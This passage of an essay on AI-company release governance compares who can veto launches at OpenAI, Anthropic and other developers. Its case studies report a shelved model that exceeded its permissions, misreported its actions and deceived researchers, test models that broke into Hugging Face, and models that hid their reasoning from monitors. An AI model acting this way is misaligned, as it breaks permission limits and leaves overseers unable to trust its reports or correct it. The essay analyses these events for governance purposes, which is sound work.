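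The Hugging Face incident is harder to blame on executives who ignored their advisers. Not For Private Gain recounts that OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed its cyber tests three days later. If the responders had held a veto, they would presumably not have used it. The public does not know whether anyone told Kolter's committee about these earlier warnings. The attack happened during testing, so the power to halt a release could not have prevented it, although the committee's responsibilities also cover model development.

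### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. It expected the model to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which cited The Wall Street Journal.

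Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that one tested whether the model stayed within what it had permission to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that the model had failed to follow instructions and had tried to deceive the company's researchers.

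These two faults make each other worse. A supervisor can correct a model that exceeds its permissions if it accurately reports what it has done, but otherwise may learn of the problem only from the damage. The risk also grows with the model's independence, which OpenAI had meant to improve. Earlier that month, the company had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope, so its successor was worse on a quality that OpenAI had just advertised.

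It is unclear who recommended shelving the model and who decided. Jain explained the decision to the press, but she may not have made it. Under the framework, the choice belonged to Altman or his delegate, normally with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Kolter's committee could also have required OpenAI to shelve the model. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the promise does not cover models it decides not to deploy. Employees can ask for a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, so they may know more than the public.

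A failed test may also have stopped the model before anyone had to argue about it. OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra's safety mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Such a rule would give the testers considerable influence without a veto, because a manager who wanted to go ahead would first have to set aside a failed result. The overview does not say who may do that.

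OpenAI followed its measurements in both cases. In 2025 it released the update, which had tested well, although some testers were uneasy, and in 2026 it shelved a model that had tested badly. The second decision therefore does not show that OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches on qualitative concerns alone. Evidence of that would be a case in which the company delayed a launch because experienced people had doubts, even though the test results were good.

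OpenAI had nevertheless learned something between the two decisions. In 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy, but in 2026 it was measuring deception and whether a model stayed within limits, and it was willing to act on the results. Turning a tester's vague worry into a test may be the most lasting way to give the tester influence, because a measurement is harder to dismiss than an impression, though this doesn't help with worries that nobody has yet turned into a test.

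Circumstances also made it easier to shelve the model. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before, so it still had new products to sell. By late October it was publishing safety information about GPT-6.1 Terra, another model in the series. And after the Hugging Face incident, a model that exceeded its permissions would have been particularly embarrassing. Similarly, NASA could bring Starliner back empty in 2024 because it had another spacecraft for the crew. Shelving a model would be a harder test if the company badly needed it and a competitor was about to overtake the company.

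Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for making it. His objection would apply even if every adviser at OpenAI had a veto, because the company would still be judging its own product.

### Three dismissals

On 9 October 2026, less than two weeks after shelving the model, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

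The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

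Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company whose models can carry out cyberattacks has good reasons to control information about them. But an outside evaluator learns little if the staff who know most about a model tell it only what the company has cleared. Both sides could be sincere if the researchers believed their work required them to be more open than the policies allowed.

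Schonland also risked his post if a report left headquarters without approval, but he knew the rule in advance and thought it reasonable. OpenAI and its former researchers disagree about what the rule was and whether it was the real reason they lost their jobs. Their dispute is about sharing information, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to an adviser who recommended against a launch through the proper channels. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns, under a company policy, about possible violations.

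The case does show that the committee's veto does little to protect the people whose warnings the committee might need. Under the memorandum, Kolter's committee can halt a release, but the company does not have to consult it before dismissing a safety researcher. Other researchers will also have to decide how candid to be without knowing which account is true. If they believe Korbak, some will say less to outsiders, even if OpenAI's account is true.

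In November OpenAI gave outside evaluators a more formal position. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it began a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce under protocols that cover disputes and discussions with employees. The protocols should make it clearer when a researcher may talk to METR, but how much he tells its assessors will still depend partly on whether he thinks his job is safe.

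## Anthropic and other developers: who must approve a release

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares the final decision on a release with a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out the officer's duties, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. The experts who test the models only advise, as they do at OpenAI.

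### The officer and the chief executive

Much of the procedure concerns the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's experts assess how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by sabotaging the company's own research. They draft the report, and other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments go to Amodei and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it should go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board of directors and to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

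The officer also approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy and settles how to interpret it.

Read literally, the policy gives the officer a veto, because Amodei cannot supply the officer's approval himself. But unlike NASA's rules, it has no procedure for a disagreement between the two. It does not require them to take one to the board, which would be the obvious place. It also has no rule about who appoints the officer or who may dismiss him. If Amodei can do both, the veto depends on his willingness to accept it.

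The choice of officer therefore matters. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is much harder to push aside than an ordinary employee. But a chief science officer has a stake in the models his colleagues are building, which is the kind of conflict of interest the Columbia inquiry wanted NASA to avoid.

The rule about comments gives the experts some protection, because if Amodei and the officer approve a plan over the experts' objections, the board and the trust will receive those objections along with the decision. This nearly puts an override on record, although the two decision-makers need not answer each point. At least 200 employees must also receive the full report. Until July the requirement covered all staff with regular clearance, who now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic attributed the change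 to the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth.

Anthropic does not write a Risk Report for each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. Staff may therefore have been using the model for weeks before the analysis is published.

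### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its power comes from a special class of shares, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

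The trust has no general power to stop a release. Its approval is required only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. But the officer interprets the policy, and so decides whether the argument was important enough to trigger this requirement. The trustees might therefore never get to vote on a case they would have considered doubtful.

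In April 2026 the trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic 2026, log of changes). The reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot block anything. They normally have 30 days to comment, starting at about the time the board and the trust receive the report, so their criticisms may arrive after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier.

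The trust could also replace four directors, and a new board majority could then replace Amodei. That would be a drastic and probably slow way to settle an argument about one model. The founders might also be able to prevent it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its formal powers fit that description, since most concern who runs the company.

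Anthropic filed the prospectus in October 2026, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Stokel-Walker found that it did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" to defer to the board. Frazier also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

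The *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the release decision to Amodei and the officer. But Anthropic adopted the policy voluntarily, and the board can change it after consulting the trust, even without the trust's consent.

### The revision of February 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. If a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, the earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

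Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic no longer commits to following them if other developers don't. It promises to delay work in two situations, both involving models that could do the work of its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses that lead. If all its close competitors have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

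Neither promise applies when the race is close and some competitors are careless, which is when commercial pressure to go ahead would be greatest. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

The revision did little to change who makes the decision, and Anthropic describes its governance commitments as similar to the earlier ones. But the officer's position is weaker. Under the old policy, an officer who refused a release could point to a missing safeguard and a public promise. Under the new one, the officer may have to persuade Amodei that a model's dangers outweigh its benefits, including the benefit of keeping Anthropic among the leading companies. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position before the Challenger launch, when they had to defend their judgement without an established limit to cite.

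In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate. That lets its leaders be more cautious than the policy requires, but it does not help an officer who wants to pause when the leaders do not.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that the danger to society depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. RogerDearnaley made a version of this argument in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If fast development has about an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic does it, but only 60 per cent when anyone else does, then stopping alone would reduce the chance of a good outcome.

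The calculation leaves out the effect of Anthropic's presence on everybody else. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic develops the decisive system first, and *d* the amount by which its competing lowers the chance of success for all the companies, because they hurry. If it competes, the chance that things go well is

0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) − *d* = 0.6 + 0.2*p* − *d*

and if it stops, the chance is 0.6. Competing is better only if *d* is less than 0.2*p*. With a one in three chance of being first, Anthropic would do more harm than good if its participation lowered everyone's odds by more than about seven percentage points.

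Anthropic and its critics disagree largely about the size of *d*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but believes Anthropic's example pulls other companies towards better practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the standards Anthropic is trying to set "woefully inadequate", and thinks its race for capability encourages others to race too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, some of whom argued that it had pushed the industry closer to using AI to build ever more capable successors.

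Nobody can measure *d*, and the figures of 80 and 60 per cent are guesses too. Anthropic also has an interest in believing that it is safer than its competitors. That is a good reason for someone outside management to approve the argument. The new policy gives the board and the trust that role, if the officer recognises that the case has arisen.

### The delay and the pause

In his essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei described two decisions that some news reports treated as one. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, the most advanced ones, and pushed back some launches.

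Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that "we recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation. Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead.

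If the race is that close, Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead probably did not apply, and the company was using its freedom to be more careful than the policy required. Amodei's "we" may include the officer, who has to approve development decisions, but no public evidence shows that the officer refused to let training start or that anyone had to overrule Amodei. On this evidence, the company's leaders chose to delay training.

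Specialists seem to have had more influence on the release pause. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Somebody had to test the classifiers and report that they were not good enough, much as OpenAI's evaluations had counted against GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

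A chief executive's acceptance of a bad test result does not show that the safety team could have stopped him from ignoring it. Showing that would require a case in which Amodei wanted to release a model and the officer refused. There may have been one that outsiders don't know about, since the company does not publish such disagreements. The officer's power may also have an effect without a refusal, if managers hold back plans they know the officer would reject.

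Another commenter on the LessWrong post, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. This makes a gap in the schedule less likely to be the whole explanation, because disguising one would not require moving so many people.

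Anthropic could also afford to wait. It had raised $81 billion in a share sale earlier that month, and its shares rose about 7 per cent after it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Like OpenAI when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic was not desperate for a new model when it made its decision.

Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress by January was not satisfactory. But the people who imposed the delay will also judge that progress. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but within weeks it had slowed down. Its leaders could reverse that decision just as quickly. They have been more cautious about adopting another of Amodei's proposals, that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model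 to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

### Doubts among the staff

Six days before the essay, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed some unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

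Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are in companies with thousands of staff. But their account of the danger fits what OpenAI had already disclosed about GPT-6 Astra and its monitors.

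Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security work. The delay therefore came before the article and was not a response to it, though it could have been a response to the same worries inside the company.

Anthropic's official channels might not have suited these employees. Staff can report a suspected breach of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint concerns the officer, they can take it to a member of the board. But an executive who weighs the risks and decides to release a model may be following the policy exactly, in which case an employee who disagrees with the decision has no breach to report. He can comment on the Risk Report if he has the chance, but after that his position is much like Dyson's at Bomber Command.

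Some people at the companies want to keep the strongest models for internal use. That would satisfy a rule covering only releases but leave some of the most serious dangers unaddressed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Anthropic officer's approval covers development as well as deployment, so it is broader than a power to stop a launch.

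### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Other large developers have safety frameworks too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 frameworks and found that nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have both. Meta, for example, promises to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk.

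These conditions establish when a company should stop, but someone has to decide whether a model has met them. The table shows who decides under the three companies' frameworks as of late 2025.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block | Must an override go on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | The same body, by rejecting the safety case | No stated rule |
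| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and make the case for deployment | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives | No stated rule |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts who assess the risk | Senior leaders | The same leaders | No stated rule |

The last column follows from the others. None of the three frameworks gives the people who test a model their own power to refuse a release, so there is no refusal for a superior to override. If senior leaders at Meta disagree with their experts, they are rejecting advice, as Harris could reject the advice of Dickins's section. Google DeepMind's arrangement could be stricter in practice, because a governance body may include people who are not responsible for the product. How strict it is depends on who sits on the body and how much they know about the model.

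### The Bing test

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a stronger rule on paper, under which a joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve powerful new models before either company released them to the public. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had gone ahead without the board's approval. He said the company had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased.

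Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some small trials of Bing had included an early version of the model, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

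Nobody asked the board to approve the test in India, so there was no decision to overrule. The engineers who ran Bing could evidently switch on the new model for some users without the board's approval, and a small trial may not have seemed to them like a release, even though its users were members of the public. Microsoft's release process needed something like NASA's certificate of flight readiness, so that a missing approval would have stopped the test before it reached any users.

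## Advice, sign-off or veto: the arguments and two models

Few bodies have had the power that Microsoft and OpenAI gave their Deployment Safety Board on paper. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies only one ethics board whose decisions bound a company, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. The others gave advice, with mixed results. Google announced its board and closed it a week later, after a dispute over the members. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did not consult its board before announcing a plan to put them on drones for use in schools, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Public resignations can embarrass a company, but members who resign can no longer advise it.

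Schuett and colleagues described how a company could go further by signing a contract with a separate organisation and promising to follow its decisions on releases. If the company broke the promise, it would owe damages, but the organisation could not physically stop the release. A board made up of employees could hardly bind the company, because management could dissolve it. Schuett and colleagues thought binding boards would probably reduce risk more, and expected many companies to oppose them for the same reason.

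Some people working on AI ethics had already asked for a veto over AI systems. Participants in a workshop described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) wanted it to exist at many levels, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, investors and board members. They were thinking partly of whether a system should be built at all, a question that comes long before release.

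### The case for a veto

An AI company earns money from releases and falls behind competitors when it delays them, so the executive who decides is under pressure to go ahead. If the model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. The wartime argument for the advisory rule was that the commander would answer for the result. An executive may lose his job, but no company could compensate for the thousands of deaths that OpenAI's framework gives as an example of severe harm. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, argues that at a minimum somebody without a conflict of interest should take part in such decisions. A safety team whose members own shares in the company does not fully meet that minimum.

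Supporters of a veto also point out that some releases cannot be undone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent or limit it beforehand. A company that wrongly delays a safe model can release it a month later, but it cannot take back the weights of a dangerous model once it has published them. This argument is much weaker for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days with its flattering update to GPT-4o. Withdrawing a model does not, however, undo an attack that somebody has already carried out with it.

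In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz applied the argument to the first version of that framework. He worried that the process had no veto points and proposed requiring all four groups involved to approve a risky release. Each group would also have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency. He thought such a system would have prevented the Challenger launch. He is probably right, since Thiokol's engineers firmly opposed the launch and lacked only the power to refuse.

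However, requiring four approvals can block safe launches. If each group wrongly refused one safe launch in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of safe launches would go ahead. Groups that read the same test results would often make the same mistakes, so they would block fewer safe launches but also add less protection. Mowshowitz wanted groups to be able to disagree without using the veto, which would reduce wrongful refusals if they saved the veto for serious cases.

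### The case for advice only

The wartime argument from candour applies to AI companies too. Engineers may mention an odd result to a colleague who can only advise, but keep it from one who could stop a launch they have worked on for a year.

Schuett and colleagues note that a company can withhold information from an ethics board, delay it or hide it in long documents. They suggest that the board build good relationships with a few trusted employees, which is easier for members who work at the company because they know more people there. A veto could damage those relationships, though Schuett and colleagues do not make that argument. They do say that employees on an internal board would find it harder to oppose management openly, and would have less protection if they did.

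A veto might also make the safety team itself less candid. An adviser can write that a result worries him and leave the executive to decide what to do. If the same sentence would stop a launch, he may soften it to avoid a fight he expects to lose. But advisers who depend on the person receiving their findings may soften them too, as Dickins did for Harris. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) supports giving AI companies internal auditors, who examine a company's risk management and report to its board, but he warns of a similar danger, that senior management can capture them.

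Another objection is that executives may stop feeling responsible for a launch once somebody else has to approve it. Similarly, Schuett and colleagues write that other staff might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on the ethics board to do it. This would be particularly harmful if the board had time only for a quick check.

When specialists only advise, it can also happen that nobody takes responsibility for the decision. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes technology companies in which ethicists make recommendations and colleagues see the product manager as the decision-maker. The product manager may not see the job that way, and may lack the time and independence to refuse anything. The ethicists then believe they have passed their concern to a gatekeeper, when the product manager is just trying to meet a deadline.

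The power attached to a post also affects who gets it. A chief executive who knows that the head of safety can block any release has a strong reason to appoint somebody agreeable, but might accept a much more critical person as an adviser who can only persuade. The veto could therefore go to someone who seldom notices a reason to use it. Letting an independent board make the appointment would reduce this problem, though the board would still need to know which candidates were good at finding faults.

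### Recording an override

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping a detailed record of each important decision. This would suit a sign-off because the record shows who overrode a refusal. Before a decision takes effect, the company writes down who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or reverse the action, and it adds the outcome later. An outside supervisor reads the whole record, while the public sees a summary that names the person who decided but not the people who objected. A junior engineer could therefore object without colleagues or future employers learning of it from the summary.

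Executives might become too cautious if every bad result counted against them. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare them to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would have reviewers judge whether the executive disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing, not just whether the launch turned out well. Griffin's decision to launch Discovery would rate fairly well by this standard, since he heard the objections and publicly explained why he was going ahead.

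They also warn against counting how often a safety team stops a launch, because a high count might result from good supervision or from poor earlier checks. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after somebody objected. Blackett would have received credit for the larger convoys under that measure, although he never stopped anything.

A record deters careless overrides better than confident ones. An executive who believes the safety team is wrong will sign without much worry. Overrides can also become routine, as NASA's waivers for the shuttle did. The record works best if somebody outside the project reads the overrides together and checks whether the same executive keeps dismissing the same kind of warning.

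### Fixing the criteria beforehand

A company can also decide, before it knows the test results, what would stop a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long the company took to build each new generation of models and how long an independent team took to check it. The figures would show whether checking was falling behind, though they do not claim that a check should take any particular fraction of the building time. A separate rule, published in advance, would list the evaluations and incident reviews the company must finish before taking the next step.

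They use the escape of OpenAI's models to show why the timing matters. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A rule requiring staff to finish reviewing an incident before running similar tests might have brought the audit forward, if somebody had classed the traffic as an incident. For much the same reason, the Columbia inquiry wanted NASA's independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly.

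*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) proposes giving a collective body the power to veto research when fixed triggers are met. In one example, a veto applies to work directly usable in autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, if there is also specific evidence such as military funding. It does not apply merely because a general technique might someday help a weapons maker. The proposal gives the power to a body because one person might use it out of bias, political motives or self-interest. The fixed triggers also prevent the body from stopping work simply because its members dislike it.

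A company can set clear criteria without making anyone responsible for applying them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the Abu Dhabi company G42 75 per cent for its rules on whether to go ahead. G42 says, for example, that it must restrict a model's deployment if it cannot achieve the necessary safeguards. But the company scored zero on whether it names a person responsible for each major risk.

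Whoever writes the criteria can make them easy to meet, and no list covers every danger. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that rules move judgement earlier, to when somebody has to define the trigger and decide how to measure it. The earlier timing is still an advantage, because people can argue about a threshold more honestly before they know which launch it will delay.

### A separate gatekeeper

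The company could keep its researchers as advisers and give the veto to somebody else, such as a committee of the board. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a similar division of work, in which a named owner manages each risk, the board oversees senior management's decisions, and independent auditors challenge them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a contract with an outside ethics board could let the company's directors override that board, but only by as large a majority as the ethics board had obtained. If the ethics board refused a release unanimously, a single director who opposed the override could keep the refusal in place.

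Rosenbacke and colleagues want to go further than the outside evaluation that some AI companies have allowed. They propose a supervisor who would work inside the company but whom an independent body would pay, from a fund that all the companies pay into. The supervisor could stop only actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment. Concerns would go first to a senior manager and then to the board, with a time limit at each stage. The companies could set this up by contract, though Rosenbacke and colleagues think it would need legislation to last.

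They take the idea from bank supervision, but bank supervisors can fail to use their powers. The Swiss regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's directors did use their strongest power that November, when they dismissed Sam Altman. Stokel-Walker recounts that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to AI safety. Even so, a future board would have reason to hesitate before halting a popular model.

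Separating the roles only partly protects candour. An engineer knows that a safety researcher may tell the committee what he says, so he still has some of the same reasons to be careful. The separation helps most if the researcher can investigate a rumour before reporting it and then report the fault without naming the engineer.

### Legal duties and review by outsiders

European and Californian law make parts of these middle courses compulsory, but leave the release decision mainly to the companies. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, a developer must define measurable levels for each serious risk it identifies, including at least one that its model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic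 risk. METR quotes both provisions, and neither gives a safety team the power to refuse a release.

The Californian duty to comply makes it harder for a company to ignore its own promises, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is easier to follow. Under the European rules, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies must explain in their model reports why they decided to proceed. An executive who overrode his experts would therefore have to give some reason, although he might be able to leave out their disagreement. The same paper notes that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to use a model internally than about how they decide to release it.

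The American government can already stop a release, but it has no settled procedure for doing so. Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before Launch* how the government used export controls to effectively suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and reported it to officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe.

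Sexton wants Congress to require an independent review before every release of a frontier model. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could do it, but its budget was $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. It might also be slow, and a president could use its power for political ends. The alternative is to license private verifiers paid by the AI companies. They might be quicker and less political, but they would have the same reason to please their clients that Thiokol had to please NASA.

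The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would in effect make private verifiers advisers with a duty to report and give the Secretary of Commerce the veto. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that the bill would not require anyone to decide, before a release, whether the model was safe enough.

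Opponents of compulsory approval make the same argument about cooperation as supporters of advisory safety teams. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) favours more money for CAISI and testing partnerships, which give the government access to advanced models while keeping its relationship with the companies collaborative. Most major developers had already joined voluntary testing, but they knew they could leave, and a company with something serious to hide would be the most likely to leave.

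Encode reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, suggested that consulting regulators before a release might be better than giving them a veto. She thought the American cybersecurity agency should have had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model. An agency that has to protect computer networks can do a lot with a few weeks' warning, even if it cannot delay the release. In the same article, Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, said that government control over releases might conflict with the American constitutional rule against censoring speech before publication.

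State review would leave a company's researchers as advisers, but it would give the whole company a motive to control what the reviewers see. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed began with communications to METR, an outside evaluator with no power to block a release. If METR had had that power, OpenAI would have had even more reason to control who spoke to it.

### How much a biased adviser can say

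*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an economics paper, studies what an expert will reveal to a decision-maker who wants something slightly different. It shows that the expert will in effect report only a range within which the truth lies, and that the report can convey less as the disagreement between them grows.

To apply this to a safety team, let the right amount of caution for a release be a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the company should release the model without restrictions, and at 1 it should not release the model at all. The team knows the right number, but the chief executive knows only that every value is equally likely. He wants to choose the right number, and his loss is the square of his error. The team always prefers slightly more caution than he does, by *b*.

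Suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the executive believes whatever number he hears. The team will then report a number that is 0.1 too high. If he learns to subtract 0.1, the team will add more, and exact numbers soon become useless. A rough statement can still be believable. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that the most informative advice at this level of disagreement consists of two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The executive responds with the midpoint of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. If the right number is exactly 0.3, the team would like 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices. The team therefore prefers the lower choice when the right number is below 0.3 and the higher choice when it is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie about which side the number is on.

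A range of length *L* contributes *L*³/12 to the average loss, so advice costs the executive

0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12 ≈ 0.031

If he let the team decide, its decision would be too cautious by 0.1 every time, and he would lose only 0.1² = 0.01. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a decision-maker should generally hand over the decision as long as the disagreement is not too large compared with his uncertainty. The table gives the results for several values of *b*.

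| Disagreement *b* | Messages the team can convey | Executive's loss with advice | Executive's loss if the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

Once *b* reaches 0.25, the team can convey nothing useful, so the executive's best choice is always 0.5, which gives him an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Letting the team decide gives him a loss of *b*², which is smaller until *b* passes about 0.289. Above that, he does better to keep the decision and choose 0.5 himself.

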